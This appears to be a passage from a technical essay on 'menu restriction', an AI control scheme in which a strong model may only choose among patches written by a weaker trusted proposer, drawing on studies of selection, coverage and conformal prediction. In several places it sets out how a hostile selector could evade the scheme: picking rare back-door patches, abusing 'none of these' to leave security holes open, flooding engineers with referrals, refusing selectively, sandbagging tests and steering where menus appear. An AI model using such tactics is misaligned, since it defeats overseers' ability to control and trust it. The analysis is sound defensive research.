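A later experiment had more encouraging results. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, drew 64 answers to each problem from each of 15 models. GPT-4o then accepted or rejected each answer without seeing the solution, and the researchers measured what share of the accepted answers were right. On one set of 181 maths problems, this filtering cut Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5, a reduction of 75.7%.

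The choice of problems largely explains the contrast with the Game of 24. On average, the tested models solved these 181 problems 70% to 80% of the time. The smaller Gemma model usually wrote plenty of right answers, and GPT-4o only had to sort them from the wrong ones. Across all problems in each subject, filtering closed 30% to 50% of the gap for most pairs of models. GPT-4o also filtered the larger model's answers, so the result compares two proposers with the same judge. It doesn't show that a 9B model with GPT-4o as judge performs as well as GPT-4o answering freely.

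Filtering helps weak models more because their mistakes are easier to detect. As the judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong solutions tend to contain contradictions or obvious slips. A strong model's wrong solution is more likely to omit a case early on and then follow consistently from that mistake, so it looks sound.

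The billing menu has mistakes of both kinds. Patch 5, which only hides the error message, should be easy to reject. Patch 7 handles payments correctly until the program restarts, and a selector could miss the problem if it didn't check where the identifiers were stored. Menu restriction uses a weak proposer by design, so more of the proposer's mistakes should resemble patch 5. That should help both an honest selector and the engineers who audit its picks.

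The advantage shrinks on hard problems. Judges often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. On harder problems, they more often got their own solution wrong and so rejected a right answer. Zhou and colleagues found such mistakes in 39.1% of wrongful rejections on the hard problems. They also found little difference between GPT-4o and a much smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the easiest and hardest problems, where neither helped much. A strong selector is therefore most useful on problems of medium difficulty, which the proposer sometimes solves and the selector can reliably check.

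### Choosing an answer or already knowing it

*Selecting or Solving?*, the 2026 video study, tests the arrangement with current models. Its main test, Video-Holmes, has 1,837 multiple-choice questions with six options each. A single answer from Qwen3.5-27B was right 55.6% of the time. Taking the most common of eight answers raised this to 58.9%, and having GPT-5.6 Sol pick from the eight raised it to 62.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 78.8%.

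GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.4 of the 23.2 points available above a single answer. Counting votes, which needs no second model, would have gained 3.3. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's right answers came from outside the list, and without them its lead over voting falls from 3.1 points to 1.8. A lead that small could be chance, given how many comparisons the study made.

A selector's score alone can't show whether the selector judged the candidates well or simply knew the answer. To separate the two, the study measures the *Selection Increment*, which is a model's accuracy when it picks from the candidates minus its accuracy on the same questions without them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.0% with the candidates and 54.1% without them, so its increment was 7.9 points.

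This also means that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse at these questions than Qwen, the model whose answers it was judging, perhaps partly because it saw 32 frames of each video while Qwen saw 64. Video-Holmes therefore shows two models of similar ability doing better together than either did alone, and isn't a clean test of a strong model held back by a weak one. Muse, the other strong selector, scored 59.4% by itself and 61.9% when it picked from Qwen's answers.

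A selector can show a large increment even if it chooses badly among the candidate answers, because a model that knows little about the questions has the most to gain from seeing them. The weak model Phi-3.5-Vision answered 32.5% of the questions correctly by itself and 51.8% with the candidates, an increment of 19.3 points, but it still scored 7.1 points below simple voting.

For menu restriction, the most informative case is one where the strong model does better by answering directly. Muse did so on TempCompass, a set of questions about how things change during a video. When Muse selected from the candidates, it beat the vote by eight points but scored one point lower than when it answered without seeing them.

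| Question set | Most common of eight answers | Muse selecting | Muse selecting, with picks from outside the list counted as wrong | Muse answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | 79.2% | 87.2% | 83.3% | 88.3% |
| MLVU-Test | 73.2% | 74.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% |
| VRBench | 91.0% | 87.8% | 87.7% | 84.1% |

When picks from outside the list were counted as wrong, as they would be under menu restriction, Muse scored five points lower on TempCompass than when it answered freely. An enforced menu might recover up to a point of this, because a few of Muse's outside picks were wrong and the list may have held the right answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 1.15 points on the same questions, but the stricter scoring turns that into a loss of about three points. In both cases, forbidding the strong model's own answers lost more points than supplying the weak model's answers added.

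The problem on VRBench was different. The most common answer was already right 91% of the time, and both strong selectors scored lower because they overruled correct majorities more often than they corrected wrong ones. No selector in the study did better than choosing the most common answer when that answer was right more than about 87% of the time. If the proposer is that reliable, operators should count votes and leave the strong model out, at least for tasks where two answers can match exactly. Patches rarely match, so a vote among them would first need a way to group those that do the same thing.

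Several weak judges may also be able to replace one strong selector. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions. A single answer was right 68.4% of the time and the most common answer 72.2%. They combined the scores of 33 judges, none with more than 72 billion parameters, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. They estimated reliability mainly from how often the judges agreed, and used the right answers to only 1% of the questions. This method chose a right answer 87.7% of the time, while a perfect selector would have done so 91.9% of the time. If operators trust models of that size, they may be able to get most of the benefit of selection without running a model they distrust.

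### What coverage figures leave out

Coverage can overstate a model's ability on multiple-choice questions. Eight random guesses at a six-option question include the right answer with probability 1 − (5/6)⁸, or 76.7%. Qwen's eight answers on Video-Holmes had a coverage of 78.8%. Qwen wasn't guessing at random, since a single answer was right far more often than one time in six. But random guesses would have given the selector nearly the same ceiling and almost no help, so it would have had to solve the question by itself.

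Short numerical answers cause the same trouble. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a small model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries, the model got every problem right at least once. They recommend also reporting the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its tries. On a harder set of maths problems, the same model got 15% of them right in at least a fifth of its tries, but only 1% right in at least four-fifths.

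They also prove that pass@n is a weighted average of these shares, where the share for each τ has weight n(1 − τ)ⁿ⁻¹. For a menu of eight, half the weight falls on τ below 8.3%. Coverage therefore weights rare successes heavily.

That is a flaw in a measure of reasoning, but it can be useful in a proposer. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both are right 50% of the time on a single try. With a menu of eight, coverage is 99.6% for the first and 50% for the second. A good selector can therefore pick a correct answer much more often when the proposer is inconsistent, as long as the proposer's successes aren't lucky guesses. Lucky guesses are less likely with patches than with multiple-choice answers, because a working patch of any real length is very hard to write by chance.

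*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's samples contain when many are drawn. The researchers drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen3-14B-Base, which had been trained to predict text but not yet with reinforcement learning, and another 1,024 from a version trained by reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems, with rewards for right answers. The table gives coverage for different numbers of samples.

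| Task | Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Base | 16% | 51% | 90% |
| | Trained | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Base | 20% | 43% | 63% |
| | Trained | 26% | 46% | 64% |
| GPQA (science, multiple choice) | Base | 37% | 91% | 100% |
| | Trained | 46% | 84% | 97% |
| BoxNet (planning puzzles) | Base | 4% | 18% | 34% |
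| | Trained | 10% | 29% | 51% |

The base model's 1,024 samples included a right answer to every GPQA question, but each question has only four options. On AIME, where the answer is a whole number below 1,000, the samples included a right answer to 90% of the problems, compared with a 16% success rate for a single try. On BoxNet, they included a solution to only about a third of the puzzles. That share rose to 51% for a version of the model trained on maths, and to 67% for another trained on both maths and programming. No selector could therefore solve the other two-thirds of the BoxNet puzzles from the base model's samples, although the same model could solve many of them after further training.

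The base model can overtake the trained one when both have enough tries, as it did on AIME 2024. Researchers often discuss this reversal, but it matters little for menus. With 16 samples, the trained model had better coverage on every task in the table except GPQA, where the base model's more scattered guesses help. An operator choosing between two equally trusted proposers should compare their coverage at the planned menu length.

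Training also changed the range of approaches in the model's answers. Cheng and colleagues used another model to sort answers to 240 questions by approach. The base model's 16 answers to a question used 3.24 different approaches on average, compared with 2.66 for the trained model. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach that was missing from the base model's 16. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster method called binary search. A selector limited to the base model's answers could not have chosen binary search, however capable it was.

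The proposer may be able to write a solution that is missing from the menu. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) points out that no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%. In experiments with small models, Qu also found that a model could carry out every step of a task reliably and still never produce a complete solution. The difference between rare and impossible hardly matters for a short menu, because a menu of eight has less than a one in 1,000 chance of including a patch that the proposer writes once in 10,000 tries.

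### How many samples would the selector need?

A general result relates the length of a menu to how far a selector can change what the proposer would have done. It uses a measure of the difference between two probability distributions called *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. Let p(x) be the probability that the proposer writes a patch x. Let q(x) be its probability under a target distribution, such as the patches the strong model would write if it were free to. Then

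KL(q‖p) = Σₓ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

For each patch, the logarithm measures how much more likely the patch is under the target than under the proposer. The sum averages this over patches drawn from the target. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the target puts more probability on patches that the proposer rarely writes.

Chatterjee and Diaconis proved in 2018 that importance sampling needs about exp(KL(q‖p)) samples from p. This method estimates averages under q by giving each sample x from p a weight of q(x)/p(x). A selector can use the same weights to imitate q, picking an item at random with probability proportional to its weight. The result holds when ln(q(x)/p(x)) is usually close to its average. If this log ratio varies a lot from patch to patch, the selector may need many more samples.

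Half of the result follows from the amplification factor. A selector with a menu of n can make a patch at most n times as likely as the proposer does. The logarithm of that ratio is therefore at most ln n, and so is its average, which is the KL divergence between the selector's picks and the proposer's patches. Reproducing q exactly thus requires a menu of at least exp(KL(q‖p)) items.

Suppose the proposer fixes a bug one time in five, and the target applies only the working patches, in the same proportions as the proposer writes them. Each working patch is then five times as likely under the target as under the proposer, so the KL divergence is ln 5, or 1.61, and exp(1.61) is 5. A menu of five patches has a 67% chance of including one that works, a menu of eight 83%, and a menu of 20 about 99%. The result gives the right order of magnitude, but near-certain success takes a few times as many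 samples.

Imitating the strong model closely is much more expensive. Suppose a patch involves 20 separate design decisions, each with two possible answers. The strong model makes the better choice 90% of the time and the proposer makes it 50% of the time. For one decision, the KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

The divergences of independent decisions add up, so 20 of them total 7.36, and the selector would need about exp(7.36), or 1,570, patches to choose from. With 40 decisions, it would need about 2.5 million. A menu of eight allows a divergence of at most ln 8, or 2.08, which is enough for five or six such decisions.

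Dividing a KL divergence by ln 2 converts it into bits, the unit used earlier for the selector's freedom of choice. The patch with 20 decisions requires 10.6 bits, and a menu of eight provides three bits. But the selector doesn't have to match the strong model on every decision. If only three of the 20 decisions determine whether the patch works, a short menu may be enough. A menu therefore lets through most of the strong model's ability when that model's advantage lies in a few choices that the proposer sometimes gets right, but very little when the advantage consists of many small improvements that all have to appear in the same patch.

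The chance that a menu includes a particular kind of patch is calculated the same way whether the patch is good or bad. If the proposer fixes a bug half the time, a menu of four is a good trade-off because it raises the chance of including a working patch to 94% and lets a hostile selector multiply the risk of any rare flaw by at most four. If the proposer fixes the bug only once in 1,000 tries, a menu of eight has less than a 1% chance of including a working patch, and reaching 90% would take about 2,300 patches. A back door that the proposer writes once in a million patches would appear on a menu of that length about 0.23% of the time, compared with 0.0008% for a menu of eight. A menu long enough to give an honest selector access to the proposer's rare successes would also let a hostile selector choose equally rare flaws.

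## What happens when no good option is on the menu?

A short menu limits what a hostile selector can do, but it often lacks a good option. A selector that must return an option's number then has to pick one anyway, and the damage depends on what is missing from the menu.

Suppose that in the billing example the proposer fails to write patch 6, which stops double charges permanently. The menu still includes patch 7, which stops them until the program restarts. An honest selector picks patch 7, and customers are better off than before. The company loses only the added benefit of a permanent fix.

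Now suppose that patches 1, 4 and 7 are missing too. The unpatched program sometimes charges a customer twice, and the charge shows up in the logs. Every remaining patch either stops the program from trying again, which loses payments, or hides the error message, which lets the double charges continue without appearing in the logs. An honest selector may predict these results, but it still has to pick a patch and so introduce a new fault.

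Sometimes the right response is to change nothing. For example, a customer might order the same thing twice, forget the first order and report a double charge. If the operators asked the proposer only for eight patches, the menu will contain eight changes to a working program and no option to leave it alone. One of the patches might block any second payment of the same amount on the same day, which would stop genuine orders.

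The software determines whether the selector has to choose an option. If the software treats any reply other than a number from 1 to 8 as no answer, the selector can reject the menu by replying with something else, even if the operators never meant to allow that. The selector can't do this if constrained decoding blocks every token except those eight digits.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for building lists that contain the right answer at a guaranteed rate. It is simplest when people know all the possible answers in advance. Suppose a trusted model lists the parts of the billing program that might have caused a fault, and the operators accept lists that miss the true cause 20% of the time. They call this rate α.

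1. Engineers collect nine past faults whose causes they know.
2. For each fault, the trusted model gives every part of the program a probability of being the cause. The fault's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true cause, so a low score means the model was confident and right.
3. The engineers sort the nine scores: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90.
4. With m past cases, the threshold is the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8, the eighth position, so the threshold is 0.75.
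5. For a new fault, the list includes every part with a score of at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 25%.

If the model gives the retry code a probability of 50%, currency conversion 30%, tax 15% and discounts 5%, the list contains the retry code and currency conversion.

The guarantee relies on the new fault being the same sort of case as the old ones, so that the order in which the ten faults arrived makes no difference. Statisticians call such cases *exchangeable*. The new fault's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The list contains the true cause if the score ranks from first to eighth, which happens at least 80% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor model produces longer lists.

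A stricter promise also makes the list longer. For α = 10%, the threshold is the ninth score, 0.90, and tax is added to the list. For α = 5%, the threshold would be the tenth score, but there are only nine, so the list must include every part of the program. The engineers would need at least 19 past cases to promise 95% coverage with a shorter list.

### Lists of open-ended answers

Nobody can score every possible patch. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) instead calibrate when to stop asking a model for more answers. The model writes one answer at a time, and software discards an answer if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already on the list. The process stops when a confidence score for the whole list passes a threshold, or after 20 tries.

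If every try had the same known chance p of success, keeping the failure rate down to ε would take ln ε / ln(1 − p) tries, rounded up. A proposer that fixes a bug one time in five would need 11 tries for a 90% chance of at least one fix. Real success rates are unknown and vary from case to case, so Quach and colleagues test many combinations of thresholds on labelled cases.

Suppose the operators tolerate a 20% failure rate, and one combination leaves 10 of 100 labelled cases without an acceptable answer. If its true failure rate were 20%, ten or fewer failures would occur only about 0.6% of the time, so the combination looks safe. With 15 failures, that probability would be about 13%, which is weak evidence of safety. The method also corrects for the number of combinations it tries, and if none passes, it returns no list.

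Quach and colleagues tried this on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, and the average failure rate never exceeded the target. On the trivia questions, using the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop produced lists less than half as long, on average, as always taking a fixed number of answers.

No stopping rule helps if every try is wrong. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest failure rate that anyone can promise. The estimate is the number of labelled questions on which all of a model's tries fail, divided by the total number of labelled questions plus one. In tests with 20 answers per question from five open models, coverage usually fell short when the target failure rate was below this floor and met the target when it was above. More tries lowered the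 floor, but by less and less.

For GPT-5.4 nano's 500 menus, 105 of which held no working patch, the floor is 105/501, or about 21%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The promised rate is an average over all cases, which *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023) calls marginal coverage. Suppose one bug in ten is in the code that issues refunds. If 98% of the menus for other bugs contain a good patch but only 18% of the menus for refund bugs do, average coverage is still 90%. Quach and colleagues warn that their guarantee need not hold for a particular type of input. Operators who care most about refunds would have to calibrate on refund bugs alone, and may not have enough of them.

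The guarantee also stops holding when the cases change. If the company starts selling in a new country, its old bugs no longer represent the new ones. Quach and colleagues exclude conversations in which each prompt depends on the one before. A series of menus has the same problem, because every pick changes the program the proposer works on next.

Coverage also depends on what counts as an acceptable answer. For the X-ray reports, Quach and colleagues used another model to extract 14 labels from each report and checked whether those labels matched the ones from a radiologist's version. A patch that passes a similar automatic check may still have a security hole.

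A guarantee that the menu contains one good option doesn't limit how bad the others can be. A menu with a 95% chance of including a working patch may also include seven dangerous ones.

### People who must choose from a machine's list

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested what happens when people have to choose from a conformal list. The 2,751 participants saw distorted photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories such as bear, clock or truck. The image classifier that supplied the lists was right 84.8% of the time by itself, while people without a list were right 76.0% of the time.

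In the strict version, people could choose only from the list. A lenient version added an "Other" option that let them name any category. Across 194,407 answers, people did better under the strict version at every setting of α that gave competitive results. People with the lenient version sometimes supplied the right category when the list lacked it, but in more cases the list contained the right category and they still got it wrong. Those errors include wrong choices from the list itself, so the direct comparison of scores is the stronger evidence.

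If α is large, the method sometimes produces an empty list. Both versions then let people choose from all 16 categories, so accuracy falls towards the 76% that people achieve alone.

This is evidence for strict lists when the chooser is weaker than the system that writes them, but in menu restriction the chooser is stronger. A strict menu stops a weak chooser from making many bad exceptions, but it may also stop a strong chooser from making good ones, such as most of those GPT-5.6 Sol made on the TempCompass questions.

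### Counterfactual harm

A list can improve the average result and still make some answers worse. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies *counterfactual harm*, where a person who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong when using the list.

Suppose people classify 1,000 images and get 760 right without help. With the lists, they get 20 of those 760 wrong because the right category is missing, but they also get 100 images right that they would otherwise have got wrong. Their score rises to 840, even though the lists caused errors on 20 images, or 2% of the total.

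A person can't answer the same question for the first time both with and without a list, so Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong categories never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Under this assumption, harm occurs exactly when a person would answer correctly without the list and the list omits the right category. Researchers can count such cases from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the lists.

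No experiment can confirm this assumption for individual answers. Experiments can test a weaker version about average success rates, but that version gives only a range for the harm. The lower end is the same 2%. The upper end adds every image that people get wrong on their own and whose list contains the right category. If there are 200 such images, the range is 2% to 22%.

In data from the photograph studies, every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The researchers' method can keep the average harm below a chosen limit, but the most accurate settings exceeded a limit of 1%. The researchers also count all wrong answers as equally bad, which would be a serious simplification for patches that can lose payments.

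Operators could make a similar count for a menu. In an isolated test, the strong model would write its own patches, and engineers would count the bugs it fixed for which the proposer's menu held no working patch. This count is the minimum number of fixes lost to the restriction, because the selector may also overlook good patches on the menu. A hostile model could fail on purpose in the test, which would make the count too low.

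### The wildfire game

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended strict lists to a series of choices. Its 1,600 participants each played ten rounds of a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. On every turn, the player put out one burning tile, while the others could spread fire to their healthy neighbours. A burning tile left alone burnt out after three turns. The final score was the number of healthy tiles left.

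An AI agent trained on the game rated every burning tile, and software converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Players could choose only tiles whose ratings, after a small random boost, were within a margin ε of the top-rated tile's. They had almost no choice when the margin was 0 and could choose any burning tile when it was 1.

With the best margin, about 0.1, players earned a reward 29.65% higher than people playing without the lists and 2.31% higher than the AI agent playing alone. The reward was minus the number of tiles that caught fire, with later turns weighted slightly less. The gains therefore mean roughly 30% and 2% less fire damage, not equally large increases in final score.

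The AI agent proposed the options in this game and was by far the better player. Most of the 30% gain came from keeping people away from moves the agent rated poorly, and the people added the last 2%. The game shows that a weaker chooser can add a little to a stronger proposer, but it doesn't test whether a strong chooser can do much with a weak proposer's options.

Its lists were also safer than a menu of patches. Every list included the agent's first choice, and every move put out a fire. A poor move wasted a turn but couldn't start a new fire, whereas a bad patch can break a part of the program that was working. The researchers call this a toy game and say the approach needs testing on real tasks.

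### Adding "none of these"

The easiest remedy is to add two fixed options to every menu, "no change" and "none of these". They should be separate items because "no change" means that the program is fine and the operators can close the case, while "none of these" means that the bug is real and still needs a repair. The operators write both items themselves, so neither makes a harmful patch more likely to be on the menu.

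Models don't reliably use an option to abstain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right answer from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions with ten options each. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid. A right answer would earn four points, a wrong one would lose one, and abstaining would score zero. The table shows how four of the nine models did.

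| Model | Accuracy with the right answer listed | Picked a wrong option after its removal | Same, on questions the model had got right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column shows that ignorance isn't the main cause. Claude Sonnet 5 picked a wrong option about one time in five even on questions it had answered correctly in all three earlier runs. On a smaller set of general questions, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option 46.5% of the time across all questions. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

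Clear instructions helped. On questions it had always got right, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked a wrong option 31.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and 9.1% when it also explained that there might be no valid option. Changing the penalty from half a point to two points made little difference.

This is a weakness because a good selector should weigh the stakes. If a working patch gains G and a bad one loses L, compared with doing nothing, picking a patch is worthwhile only if its chance of working is above L/(G + L). Under Kim and Jung's scoring, that threshold is 1/5. If a bad billing patch does nine times as much harm as a working one does good, the selector should decline unless it is at least 90% sure the patch works.

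The exact wording can also matter. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an old model, on maths questions where the last of five options was always right. The model picked that option 16.7% of the time when it read "Something else" and 32.3% of the time when it read "None of the above". With eleven options, the wording made almost no difference.

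Operators might instead have software reject the menu when the selector's confidence is low. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) shows why this is risky. It tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each item on a list instead of writing text. When no item was right, two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every time anyway, with average confidence between 0.49 and 0.87 depending on the model and the task. When several items were right, the models often gave one of them less than an equal share of the probability. High confidence may therefore mean only that one patch is better than the others on a bad menu, and low confidence may mean that the menu has several good patches.

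A hostile selector could use "none of these" to block good repairs. Suppose the billing program has a security hole and all eight patches close it. A selector that had to pick a patch would close the hole, but one that may answer "none of these" can leave it open, however good the proposer is. The option is therefore much safer when a delay would do little harm than when the program needs an urgent repair.

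### Asking for another menu

After a refusal, the proposer could write a new menu. This requires enough computing to generate another eight patches, and it often fails because the proposer keeps making the same mistakes. For example, doubling nano's menus to sixteen patches covered only one more bug. A new menu is more likely to help if the proposer gets new information, such as the results of failed tests.

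Repeated requests also give a hostile selector more patches to choose from and some influence over the final menu, so operators might allow only one or two. Operators can also let ordinary software decide when to ask for more patches, by testing every patch and making a request only when every patch fails. A hostile selector then couldn't reject a menu just because the patches were good, but the tests would miss gaps that a strong model might have noticed.

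### Referring the case to a person

A person can write the missing patch or find that the bug report was mistaken, but this takes time. If 21% of 10,000 menus a day had no working patch, as with nano's menus, even a perfect selector would refer 2,100 cases a day to people. At 15 minutes each, these would take 525 hours, or the full working day of about 66 engineers. Many hard bugs would take much longer.

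A hostile selector could refer all 10,000 cases and swamp the engineers, who might then start approving patches without reading them properly. A daily limit on referrals would prevent this, but the operators would have to decide what happens once the limit is reached. If the selector must then choose from the menu, it will again face cases with no good option. If the remaining cases are left untouched, it can use up the limit on easy bugs so that an important one arriving later goes unfixed.

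Selective refusal is harder to catch. Suppose that each day the selector refers the 2,100 cases that really need a person, plus ten in which it passes over a good patch to leave a hole open. If the engineers only have time to check 100 referrals a week for passed-over good patches, they will find about one every two weeks, and it would look like an honest mistake.

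## Should the menu hold words, steps or whole answers?

A menu of complete patches can fail even when the proposer has every idea the repair needs. One patch may make the wrong change in the right part of the billing program, while another makes the right change in the wrong part. The selector has to take one patch whole, so it can't combine the good parts. It could if the menu offered single repair steps or tokens, but a hostile selector could then combine bad parts in the same way.

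### The billing repair in three sizes

If the proposer writes 16 complete patches, the selector makes one choice, worth four bits, and the amplification factor is at most 16.

Operators could instead divide the repair into five steps: find where the program sends a charge, give each payment an identifier, store the identifiers permanently, look up the identifier before charging, and write a test. The proposer drafts 16 versions of the first step, the selector picks one, and the proposer drafts 16 versions of the next step to follow it. Each choice gives the selector 4 bits, for a total of 20.

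If the proposer gets each of a patch's five steps right one time in four, it writes a fully correct patch once in 1,024 tries, and a menu of 16 complete patches includes one only 1.6% of the time. With a menu of 16 options for each step, the chance that every menu includes a correct one is (1 − 0.75¹⁶)⁵, or about 95%. The proposer writes 80 steps in both cases. But if a back door also takes five steps, each of which the proposer writes one time in four, per-step menus let a hostile selector complete it 95% of the time, compared with 1.6% for a menu of complete patches.

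The smallest items a menu can hold are tokens. With four options at each of 500 positions, the selector can choose among about 10³⁰¹ texts, which amounts to 1,000 bits of choice. If it always picked a token to which the proposer gave a 10% probability, no single pick would look odd, but the proposer would have had only a 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ chance of writing the finished patch itself. The selector is in effect the author of such a patch, so operators can no longer infer much about the patch from the proposer's lack of harmful intent.

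### How often two models prefer the same token

A strong model can write its own text through token menus only if the tokens it would choose are usually among those the weak model ranks highest. Developers of speculative decoding measured this early, because a draft saves time only where the large model accepts it. *SpecInfer* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with a model a hundredth of its size. When the large model always chose its likeliest token, that token was among the small model's top five 82% to 89% of the time. When the large model instead sampled tokens at random from its probabilities, the figure was 96% to 97%.

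*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared models of equal size before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistant's token was among the base model's three most likely tokens 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic, but they also included words that begin a warning or a refusal, such as "However" and "cannot". Two models can therefore match on most tokens even when one carries out a request and the other refuses it.

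More recent work compares small and large models on reasoning tasks. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared 7.6 million tokens written by a 32-billion-parameter model with what a 1.5-billion-parameter model would have written at each point. The two differed on 6.8% of tokens in maths, 10.3% in code and 20.2% in question answering. *Select to Think* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked separately at the 1% of positions where a small and a large model disagreed most. The table shows how often the larger or more highly trained model's preferred token was the other model's first choice, or among its top few.

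| Models compared | Positions | First choice | Among the top few |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 68M and 7B | All | 62–70% | 82–89% (top 5) |
| Llama 2, 7B, base and assistant | All | 77.7% | 92.2% (top 3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B and 32B | All | 89.2% | Not measured |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | Random | 93.4% | 100% (top 8) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | Most disputed 1% | 32.9% | 96.3% (top 8) |
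| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | Most disputed 1% | 9.9% | 84.8% (top 8) |

Agreement may fall as the text gets longer. *Test-Time Speculation* (2026) found that after 12,000 tokens, a small draft model gave the large model's preferred token a probability of about one in 600. The draft model had been trained on much shorter texts.

### Why whole answers still differ

If the strong model's preferred token is on the menu 97% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of no miss in 500 tokens is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same calculation for a model with a 3% chance of drawing an implausible token at each position, and adds that one such token can derail everything after it because the model builds on what it has already written.

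*R2R* shows the effect on real tasks. Its small and large models agreed on 89.2% of tokens, but on AIME questions the small model was right 12% of the time and the large one 57%. Fu and colleagues had another model judge which differences mattered. Some only changed the wording, such as "let us" for "let's", but 4.9% of all tokens changed the course of the reasoning. When the large model wrote 11% to 15% of the tokens, average accuracy on maths, science and programming rose from 10% to 46%, close to the 50% that the large model achieved alone.

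Misses also cluster. In the Qwen2.5 results, nearly all of them came at the most disputed positions, and a 500-token answer has about five of those. If the other 495 positions never miss, the chance that the top eight tokens include the larger model's preferred token at every position is 0.963⁵, or about 83%. An eight-token menu would then usually let the larger model write its own answer word for word.

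If the menu lacks a hostile selector's preferred word, the selector can often pick another with the same meaning. The one-in-four-million figure is the chance of an exact copy, and it doesn't show that a harmful patch in slightly different words is just as unlikely.

### Choosing only a few tokens

The selector may not need to choose at every position. Ye and colleagues let the small Qwen2.5 model write most of each answer and used the large one only at the 1% of positions where the two models disagreed most. There, the large model could pick only from eight tokens that the small model proposed. The researchers compared this with letting the large model write any token at those positions.

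| Task | Small model alone | Large model picks from eight tokens | Large model writes the token freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 20.1% | 37.5% | 40.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.7% | 72.6% | 73.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 22.9% | 55.6% | 57.0% |

The menu reduced accuracy very little. Gains over the small model alone were smaller with other model families. With the Gemma pair, for example, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 31.2% to 40.4%.

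If the selector chooses among eight options at 1% of positions, it makes five choices in an answer of about 500 tokens. Those choices total 15 bits, fewer than in the five-step repair with 16 versions of each step. This would limit the amplification factor to 32,768 if each menu were a random sample from the small model and the selector couldn't influence where the menus appear, but neither condition held in this experiment.

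A list of eight different tokens has to include unlikely ones. After "The capital of France is", a model may give nearly all its probability to "Paris" and fill the other seven places with words it would hardly ever write. A selector that picks one of those words can multiply its probability by far more than eight. When Ye and colleagues dropped the tokens that the small model rated as far less likely than its top token, between three and four options remained on average, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 81.1% to about 74% or 75%. Some of the benefit therefore came from tokens to which the small model gave very low probability.

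The software also found the disputed positions by comparing the two models' probabilities. A hostile selector could shape its own probabilities to get a menu wherever it wanted one. There are about 255 billion ways to choose five positions out of 500, so the choice of positions could carry up to 38 bits on top of the original 15.

Operators can remove that influence by letting the small model's own uncertainty decide when to ask, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Ye and colleagues had the small model ask at 1% of positions, accuracy on MATH500 was only 56.5%. It reached 78.5% when the small model asked at 20% of positions, or about 100 choices and 300 bits per answer. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with the newer Qwen3 models. The small model asked for help an average of 4.8 times per problem, based only on its own uncertainty. Having the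 strong model pick from the small model's top eight tokens raised the score on the same maths problems from 64.0% to 79.7%.

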